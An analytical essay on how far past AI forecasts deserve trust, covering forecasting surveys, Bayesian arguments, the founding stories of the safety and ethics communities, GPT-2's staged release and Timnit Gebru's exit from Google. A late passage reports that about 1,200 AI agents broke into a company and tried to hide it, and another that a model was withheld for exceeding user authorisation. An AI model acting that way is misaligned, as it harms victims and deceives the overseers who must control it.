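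That wording is typical of old forecasts and makes them hard to score. A later study, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting* (Muehlhauser, 2019), tried to measure how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, and mostly failed. Many were too vague to mark right or wrong, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Hardly any included a probability. A forecaster who is right half the time was overconfident if he claimed 90% confidence but not if he claimed 50%, so without probabilities nobody can tell how overconfident the pioneers were.

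### The people who expected a long wait

The predictions of Simon, Good and Minsky were not typical of their field. In a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, all working in or close to machine intelligence, 27% expected computers to show intelligence at the adult human level within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% in more than fifty. *Michie and overoptimism*, a post by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, finds these answers not much more optimistic than those of researchers four decades later. It also counts 63 respondents in the survey, while the best-known collection of AI forecasts has only eleven other predictions from before 1980, so the standard picture of the period comes from these few predictions.

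Some eminent people openly disagreed with the optimists. At a panel in 1961, John McCarthy told John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually read, Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that tasks such as pattern recognition might need a quite different type of computer. In 1963 he wrote that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the field's methods in 1965. Muehlhauser, who had expected to find it weak, later judged it largely correct for roughly the right reasons.

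Muehlhauser thinks that, at the time, he might have believed the optimists after fewer than fifteen hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than forty. He admits that he cannot read Dreyfus without knowing how the next fifty years went. Still, anyone who looked could have found a sober forecast. Most early papers on AI made no forecast, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it than those who expected a revolution.

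The promises also became rare after the early 1970s, partly because experts remembered what had happened to the earlier forecasts. The boom of the 1980s was about expert systems, not human-level AI. For the years 1971 to 1992, the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI, all extrapolated from trends in computer power. Promises of thinking machines were therefore intermittent over the seventy years. A few prominent people made them before about 1973, most researchers then kept quiet, and a new group of futurists took up the subject in the 1990s.

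### Ninety-five dates

The best-known statistical case for discounting AI forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). It used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between the dates were common. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions could not be distinguished from non-expert predictions or from those that had already failed.

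The comparison with amateurs rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, where "expert authority" meant roughly that the forecaster relied on expert intuition without giving further reasons. Five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong reclassified the forecasters by occupation.

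| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

In these figures, predictions differ a good deal by occupation. People trying to build general intelligence expected it soonest, perhaps because they know more about it, or perhaps because people who were already hopeful chose the work. Every group except the last still favoured dates one or two decades away, although each group is small.

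The collection also over-represents people who enjoy making predictions. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 forecasts in a cleaned version to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds that such public statements predict AI about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people do. It also confirms that the pioneers were unusual, since all six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than thirty years away, the median for the whole collection. The probability of that happening by chance is 1.6%. The data don't support the popular explanation that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, since age and predicted waiting time are almost entirely uncorrelated.

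Armstrong and Sotala recommended greatly increasing the uncertainty in any predicted date for AI. Wider uncertainty makes both earlier and later dates more plausible.

### Errors in the other direction

Since about 2021, forecasters have mostly been surprised by how fast AI improved. In 2016, Katja Grace surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2022 she put the same questions to a new sample. Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, compared their answers with events up to 2023. The 2016 group had placed six milestones too early and six too late. For the 2022 group, nine milestones arrived sooner than the median forecast and none arrived later. The group had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. It also expected machines to take until 2027 to play poker at championship level,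 which a program called Pluribus had done in 2019.

Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that makes a task sound suitably hard, and would give the same number whenever they were asked. A task that sounds six years away in 2016 would still sound six years away in 2022, when it may be only six months away. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, about half the shift we would expect if he were right.

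Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, did no better. Their records usually come from questions about politics and economics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which they predicted the best scores AI models would achieve on two tests a year later. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports the results. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, they expected 13% and the best model scored 50%. On MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than they did. By the next year he had adjusted, but according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) the superforecasters continued to guess too low.

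The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has done a larger check. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute scored the forecasts for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

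| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes are closer to one surprise than to four, because they all resulted from the same advance in language models. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Specialists thought machines would be removing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then, but the true figure was about 10,000.

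Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions and gives more weight to forecasters with good records, were more balanced. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the site in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 and found no bias overall, but forecasters had underestimated scores on tests and overestimated the growth of computing power and of published papers. Prieto warns against drawing strong conclusions from the overestimates, because the computing questions mostly concerned supercomputers that do little AI work.

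A machine that scores highly is also a long way from being able to do anyone's job. Melanie Mitchell's criticism that researchers mistake narrow success for a step towards general intelligence applies here, and forecasters who underestimated progress on MATH may still be too optimistic about human-level AI. Nobody can yet measure their accuracy on that question. But the usual reason for discounting their predictions is that forecasters always overestimate AI progress, and that has not been true over the past five years.

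The underestimates have continued. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

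#### Forecasts about mathematics

In Alexander's comparison of Grace's two surveys, opinion moved furthest on mathematics. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top mathematical journals in 2066, and in 2022 the median forecast was 2037. The expected date for AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a contest for university students, moved from 2051 to 2027.

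In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about much harder mathematics, the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of them, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

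Many of those with low estimates argued from the base rate. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in twenty-five years, so another solution within two years looked unlikely. Others pointed to the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and award, so their low estimates are weak evidence of what they expected of machines. A quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance by 2030. The base rate is a good guide only if mathematicians keep working much as they have since 2000, and some panellists with high estimates argued that AI had changed how mathematicians work.

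One of the seven is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Armstrong and Sotala had used it in 2012 to contrast projects that need only hard work and money with those that need an insight. Managers can estimate the first kind fairly well, but mathematicians seldom even try to predict when a major problem will be settled. Forecasts that extrapolate from computing power treat human-level AI as a matter of hard work, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that they often fail to show that no new insight is needed.

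### What two slumps can show

Another way to use the record is to count how many booms ended in slumps. By Laplace's rule of succession, two slumps after two booms give a 75% chance that the present boom will end the same way. That estimate falls by a third, to 50%, if the first AI winter did not happen, as the historian Thomas Haigh argues in an article.

Even the 50% depends on how one counts booms. Haigh's membership figures show AI growing throughout the 1970s, so one could treat 1956 to the mid-1980s as one long boom that ended in a slump. One slump in one boom gives 2/3, or about 67%.

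The two imaginary cases that the rule adds matter so much because there are only two real ones. They represent a prior, meaning what a person believed before looking at the evidence, and Laplace's choice describes someone with no idea whether booms end in slumps. Someone who has studied many technologies might instead think that about one boom in five ends in a slump, and hold that view as firmly as if it rested on ten cases, two with slumps and eight without. A more pessimistic person might start with eight cases with slumps and two without.

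| Starting belief (imaginary slumps, imaginary escapes) | Two slumps in 2 booms | One slump in 2 booms | 150 slumps in 200 booms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No idea (1, 1) | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Slumps are rare (2, 8) | 33% | 25% | 72% |
| Slumps are usual (8, 2) | 83% | 75% | 75% |

The three people would nearly agree after two hundred booms, whatever they had believed at first. After only two, the person who thinks slumps are rare still puts the chance of another below 50% on either version of the history, and the person who thinks they are usual still puts it well above. Each can cite the AI winters to support a belief formed on other grounds.

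These estimates are also for a fall in funding, so they are a poor guide to the chance that a forecast of human-level AI is wrong. It is more relevant to apply Laplace's rule to the years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 in which nobody built such a machine. After *n* years without one, the rule gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that one will arrive in the next *m* years. In 1976, after twenty years, the chance for the next twenty was 20/41, or 49%. In 2026, after seventy years, it is 20/91, or 22%.

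So the long wait does justify some discount. On this calculation, it cuts the twenty-year chance by more than half but leaves it well above zero. The calculation treats success as no more likely in 2026 than in 1966, so it ignores everything researchers have learned since.

### The forecaster who always says "soon"

Suppose that every year since 1960 a forecaster has predicted that human-level AI will arrive within twenty years, and that a listener already puts the chance of this at 30% before hearing this year's prediction. By Bayes' rule, the listener should multiply the odds by the probability that the forecaster would make this prediction if AI were near, divided by the probability that he would make it if AI were far off. He makes it in either case, so both probabilities are 1 and the listener's estimate stays at 30%.

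Listeners are therefore right to ignore such a forecaster, but doing so gives them no reason to think AI will come late or never. For the announcement to lower a listener's estimate that AI is near from 30% to 10%, the forecaster would have to be nearly four times as likely to say "soon" when AI was far away as when it was near, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone's predictions have followed that pattern. A listener who had earlier raised an estimate because of the forecaster's word should undo that increase but go no lower. Alexander describes the usual mistake as reasoning that since we don't know AI is coming soon, it must be coming late, and adds that others make the same mistake in reverse.

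Most forecasters change their predictions over time, and a forecast carries more information when it comes from someone who used to say something else. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once thought that anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. In 2023 he said that progress had caught him completely off guard, in an interview that Planned Obsolescence quotes. Hofstadter was not one of the people who had been promising thinking machines since the 1960s, so their failures are no reason to discount his change of mind. He could still be wrong, and since many people revised their views after seeing the same few language models, a hundred such revisions are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions.

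Company leaders' predictions are harder to judge. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. A chief executive who is raising money has a reason to predict that superintelligence is near whether or not it is, but also sees unreleased systems before the public does. We cannot tell from the history of the 1960s whether the incentive or the early access matters more.

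### When, and how bad

A warning about dangerous AI usually combines two estimates: the chance that a sufficiently capable machine will exist by some date, and the chance that it will cause great harm if it does. Multiplying them gives the chance of harm from such a machine by that date. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with 2050 as the most likely midpoint. Someone who accepts the 80% and thinks such a machine has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would put the risk at 4%. If the old failures persuade that person to halve the first number, the risk falls to 2%. The 5% stays the same, because Simon's and Good's errors about dates are not evidence about how dangerous such a machine would be.

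Some warnings about AI don't predict when something will happen, so missed dates are no reason to discount them. In 1960, Norbert Wiener wrote that machines might carry out instructions in ways nobody wanted, which could happen in any decade. His argument may be weak for other reasons, but the forty years a computer took to win at chess are not evidence against it.

Skill at forecasting AI progress also does not show whose judgements of risk are sound. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. In a separate project, it brought together participants who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and others who put it at 0.12%. The superforecasters' poor guesses about mathematics are therefore a reason to distrust their predicted dates, but weak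 evidence about their judgement of danger.

The computer scientists surveyed in 1972 treated when human-level AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be as separate questions. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that they divided roughly evenly between calling the risk of an AI "takeover" negligible and calling it substantial, while far fewer called it "overwhelming". Only 27% of them expected human-level machines within twenty years, so some of those concerned about the danger did not think it was close.

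That June ten men from the field and related industries, including McCarthy and Donald Michie, met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the threats that such machines might pose to humanity. McCarthy thought that programs could probably surpass people in every way, but that nobody knew when, because some fundamental discoveries were still missing. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) shows that the participants predicted risks but put off acting on them until machines were more capable, on the ground that 1972 was "too early". Powell calls this disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding. Michie certainly had reason to worry about money, with Lighthill's report only a year away. But a researcher who guessed that such machines were fifty years away could also have sincerely believed, because of that guess, that precautions could wait.

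## What do the AI safety and AI ethics communities say about their own origins?

In 1972, some computer scientists already saw a substantial risk of an AI "takeover", but members of the AI safety community usually start their history around 2000, when the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their story, a few people saw a danger, the experts ignored them, and events proved them right. The AI ethics community's best-known story dates from December 2020, when Google and Timnit Gebru parted ways. It also includes a warning that powerful people dismissed, but the danger comes from a company rather than a machine that nobody can control.

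### Warning, dismissal, vindication

David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, believes he was the second person to enter AI largely because he feared it could end in human extinction. In late 2012 he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks and decided that machines with human abilities were a couple of decades away. He had previously assumed they would take a century. The next year he began a master's degree at Montreal, half expecting the experts to have good reasons for not worrying. By his account, most of them had hardly thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would probably consume the planet, and the others looked at him as if he were mad.

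Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the subject harder to avoid in 2014. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, played down the fears on Radio Canada and emailed the research group about it. The argument that followed ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger recalls that mockery gave way to polite indifference over the next few years. He says he later initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, which Bengio and Hinton signed.

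Krueger's memories also suggest how a founding narrative can lead researchers to dismiss a warning. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's main textbook, began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013, and Krueger recalls that deep-learning researchers wrote him off as a relic of symbolic AI. They had just come through their own years of neglect, so they had little reason to defer to that camp or to welcome the idea that their success might be bad news. This is only Krueger's recollection of one circle of researchers, and they may simply have found Russell's arguments weak, as Bengio evidently did at the time.

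Another version of the story counters the charge that company heads invented AI risk to advertise their products. Katja Grace recalls that in 2009 about twenty people in the southern San Francisco Bay Area were already preoccupied with the danger. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Krueger likewise told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the concerns go back decades. These dates show that company heads did not invent the concern, because other people had already published it.

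The communities' accounts of their origins do not settle whether companies now exploit the fear of extinction, since a company can benefit from a sincere, old fear that it had no part in starting. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that executives may be exploiting the fear. Its page *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* argues that their motives reveal nothing about how a very intelligent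 machine would behave.

### From "we were right" to "trust us"

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, has given the most careful argument for trusting the community because of its past. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and was alarmed to find that they mostly wanted to talk about AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that didn't exist would distract them from the world's poorest people. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews now calls this a mistake. He had met several people at the conference who were then unknown, including Chris Olah, who went on to found a branch of research into how neural networks work inside, and Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

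Matthews had reasoned that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He concludes that those institutions were worse at prediction than he had supposed. He now gives much more weight to the people who expected AI to transform society, and he cites some of their recent forecasts. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford predicted the events of 2025 accurately, although they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and actual investment was on course to reach $650 billion to $700 billion. Matthews still doubts the wildest predictions, such as economic growth of 30% a year, but he no longer dismisses them. He discloses that he works for the foundation once called Open Philanthropy, which has funded much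 of the community.

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) argues that the reasonable-sounding experts who call AI a con or a bubble have been wrong for a decade, while the strange-sounding ones who expect catastrophe have been right. He asks readers to choose between them.

Bregman's choice leaves out everyone who expected rapid progress and welcomed it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029 and looks forward to it. Progress has vindicated such optimists as much as the people who are afraid. Suppose that in 2015 a listener gave a 60% chance to slow progress, 30% to fast progress that turns out well, and 10% to fast progress that ends in disaster. Fast progress rules out the first possibility, and the other two rise proportionally to 75% and 25%. The listener should now consider disaster two and a half times as likely.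 But a good outcome remains three times as likely as a disaster, because fast progress alone is not evidence for one over the other.

Evidence about how AI systems behave is more useful here. Members of the safety community had long argued that capable systems would pursue their tasks in ways their makers had not authorised. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, coordinated a break-in at the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 and then tried to cover it up. Few optimists predicted anything like this, so the episode favours the people who were afraid, but it falls far short of showing that such systems could or would kill everyone.

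The community's success at forecasting also does not mean that its work has made AI safer. Some effective altruists suspect that companies would have done much of the same research anyway, because customers want reliable products. Others worry that the community's early warnings sped up the race to build AI by drawing ambitious people into the field and helping the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI start their companies.

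In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander applies the argument from track records to a critic, the psychologist Steven Pinker. He writes that with each generation of OpenAI's language models, starting with GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker seems to have thought further gains in intelligence implausible. If so, Pinker has a poor feel for the pace of progress. But Alexander also quotes Pinker's argument that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, which would limit even a very clever machine. Someone with a bad forecasting record could be right about that. Pinker (2026) continued the exchange in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, where he distinguished AI safety from AI doom.

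Trust matters most when outsiders cannot check the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the community's warnings became much more urgent in autumn 2026, largely because of a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was moving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI itself. Anthropic redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive. Readers who trust METR because its circle was right before are relying on reputation instead of the redacted data.

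### Which of them was right?

In 2025 Yudkowsky publicly disputed this account of the AI safety community's past, which makes the community sound as if it held a single opinion. As he remembered it, Open Philanthropy and its allies at Oxford had been badly wrong to believe that human-level AI was about thirty years away and that the chance of ruin was below 10%, and they had directed money and publicity accordingly. He cited a 2020 report by Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, that gave a median date of 2050 for AI as momentous as the Industrial Revolution, and an estimate by the foundation's Joseph Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%.

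Yudkowsky asked for evidence that anyone who expected advanced AI sooner and thought catastrophe more likely had controlled substantial funds before ChatGPT. He would not count dissenting talks or friendly debates, because an organisation can tolerate dissenters without letting them decide anything.

Several people with inside knowledge disagreed. One thought that most of the foundation's AI safety spending had targeted exactly the scenarios he described, with AI arriving sooner and the risk above 10%, partly because staff believed they could do more good in those cases. Another had helped build the model behind a report on how suddenly AI might take off. The report came out after ChatGPT, but the model and its main argument had existed since December 2021. Someone else recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to the foundation took early arrival dates for AI seriously but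 insisted on secrecy. They feared that speaking openly would lead others to conclude that AI was important to build and to overlook the danger.

The participants also disagreed about who had forecast well. Cotra's defenders pointed out that her 2020 report predicted $1 billion training runs by 2025, whereas superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost only $35 million. Yudkowsky's critics cited his 2017 even-odds bet that AI would have killed everyone by 2030, and his December 2022 guess that enlarging ChatGPT alone would not produce human-level AI and that the remaining progress would take surprisingly long. He replied that he had never offered a better date than Cotra's. He had said that her method was invalid and that, if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her dates were too late.

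These are recollections by people with reputations at stake. Grant files could show where the money went, but not the private beliefs of the people who approved it. The 2018 talk raises another problem, because people cannot earn public credit for a forecast they kept secret. An outsider who wants to trust the people who were right must first work out who they were, and those people disagree with each other.

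### GPT-2, the remembered false alarm

Critics of the vindication story often cite GPT-2 as a counterexample. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage of text, and held back the full version. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications", and listed fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which many people now remember the company using. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

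Journalists soon made this sound more dramatic. Slate's *When Is Technology Too Dangerous to Release to the Public?* (2019), published a week later, collected some of the headlines. *Metro* said the model was so powerful that OpenAI must keep it "locked up for the good of humanity", and a *Guardian* column told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. Slate's own headline was already close to the familiar phrase, although the article itself doubted the alarm.

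Researchers and campaigners were divided from the start over OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake text had never been so easy to produce and that social media had never been so important as a source of truth. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard of the teaching organisation fast.ai set out a case for releasing the model but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so. The digital-rights group EFF objected mainly to how OpenAI had handled the decision, particularly that it hinted at dangers without backing them up.

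OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The sizes in the table count parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Larger versions might be misused |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the first, but many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Little sign of misuse so far |
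| November | 1.5 billion | Hardly more convincing than the August version, and no strong evidence of misuse |

The last judgement rested partly on a survey by Cornell researchers, in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. OpenAI reported that the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found nobody doing so. By August, five other groups had built their own copies of the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of OpenAI's report.

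The alarm about GPT-2 was false if it meant that the model itself would do great harm. From November 2019, anyone could download the full model, and nobody has traced a disaster to it. Staged release doesn't explain this, because its last stage made the full model public. But the kind of misuse OpenAI had warned about did come with better models. Since 2024, the company has repeatedly reported closing accounts that used its products for covert propaganda.

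People who see GPT-2 as a sensible precedent argue that companies should practise caution before they need it. OpenAI described the model's release as a "test case" for developers of more powerful models. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 report on the release, later found in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that some researchers still recommended this method of release despite the debate it had caused. She also gave an example of it failing. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but the model itself leaked twelve days later.

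Journalists retold the GPT-2 story in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, as if OpenAI had written it in 2019, and recalls that some researchers considered the decision wise and others a publicity stunt. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* notes that Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's research director in 2019, now ran Anthropic. It says that far more powerful models than GPT-2 had appeared without "unleashing Armageddon", but that this time "he might be right".

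Both articles relied on evidence about Mythos rather than on the memory of GPT-2. Mythos had found serious flaws in every major operating system, one of them 27 years old. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* also mentions GPT-2, then reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. The doubters it quotes did not cite GPT-2 either. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected that Mythos had faced almost no defences in those tests. Three articles by journalists are a small sample, but they mostly used the remembered false alarm as an introduction and based their arguments on evidence about Mythos.

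Withholding a model soon became less unusual. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. The company had observed this fault in the model itself, whereas in 2019 it had been guessing how strangers might use its model.

Alexander and the critics of GPT-2's release can both be right about 2019, because he uses the model to show who foresaw that language models would keep improving, while the critics are concerned with who exaggerated the harm GPT-2 itself could do.

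### Timnit Gebru and Google

In 2020 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and five colleagues wrote a paper called *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. One of their examples was GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. They cited a survey in which 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. They argued that a model trained on such a sample would absorb the views of people who were already over-represented online, however large the sample was. They also objected to the energy used in training and to datasets too large to document. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that strung together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning, and said that readers would supply a meaning that was not there.

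Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper. In November 2020 a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their supporters, telling them that their work on diversity was achieving nothing. On 2 December, while she was on holiday, Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately and cited that email.

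Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline and that reviewers needed two weeks. He said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Google had respected her decision to resign. Gebru said Google had fired her. Colleagues supported her with figures suggesting that nearly half of Google's papers went through review with a day's notice or less. More than 2,500 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the way the episode had led some staff to question their place at the company, but did not say that Google had fired her.

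The argument over the word "resign" is partly about timing, because Gebru had offered to leave on certain terms and Google chose the date. Google's motive matters more for the founding narrative. If the colleagues' figures are right, lateness alone does not adequately explain how Google treated the paper. But the email gave Google a separate reason to be angry with her, so the record does not show that it got rid of her for criticising its products. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her messages for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential documents out of the company.

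The AI ethics community concludes from the episode that companies cannot be trusted to judge the harm their own products do. It sees danger in who owns AI and whom AI harms, and considers that danger already present. A year to the day after leaving Google, Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is independent of the large companies. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares DAIR's statement of research philosophy with a text by MIRI and a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. MIRI sees the danger in a machine that pursues its own goals to humanity's detriment, while Andreessen sees it in fear and regulation that would hold technology back. DAIR is concerned with harm to marginalised people and wants communities to be free to refuse a technology entirely.

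One manifesto per group is weak evidence of what its members think. Gebru's view of AI predates her quarrel with Google. In 2018, she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Her departure from Google probably confirmed her view and gave other people a vivid reason to share it.

Google may have treated Gebru badly, and the paper may also have been partly mistaken. Its comparison of language models to parrots has become a poor guide to what they can do. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, one of Anthropic's mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased Claude model, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. The paper's complaints about skewed data,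 energy and missing documentation do not depend on the comparison. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also warned that extremists could use such models to produce propaganda. The two communities shared this fear, and OpenAI had commissioned research on the danger in 2019.

Bender has since applied the lesson about companies to their warnings. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her describing talk of danger to humanity as part of a pattern of unsubstantiated "claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* treats the attention Coxon received as a product of the industry's "narrative capture", and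 cites Bender on how the news media decide who counts as an expert. Gebru's case might have encouraged sympathy for Coxon as another insider who had fallen out with an employer, but the two made different accusations. Gebru had accused Google of overlooking harm to particular people, while Coxon's warning implied that the industry's products were immensely powerful, which is also what the industry wants customers to believe.

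### Histories written by critics

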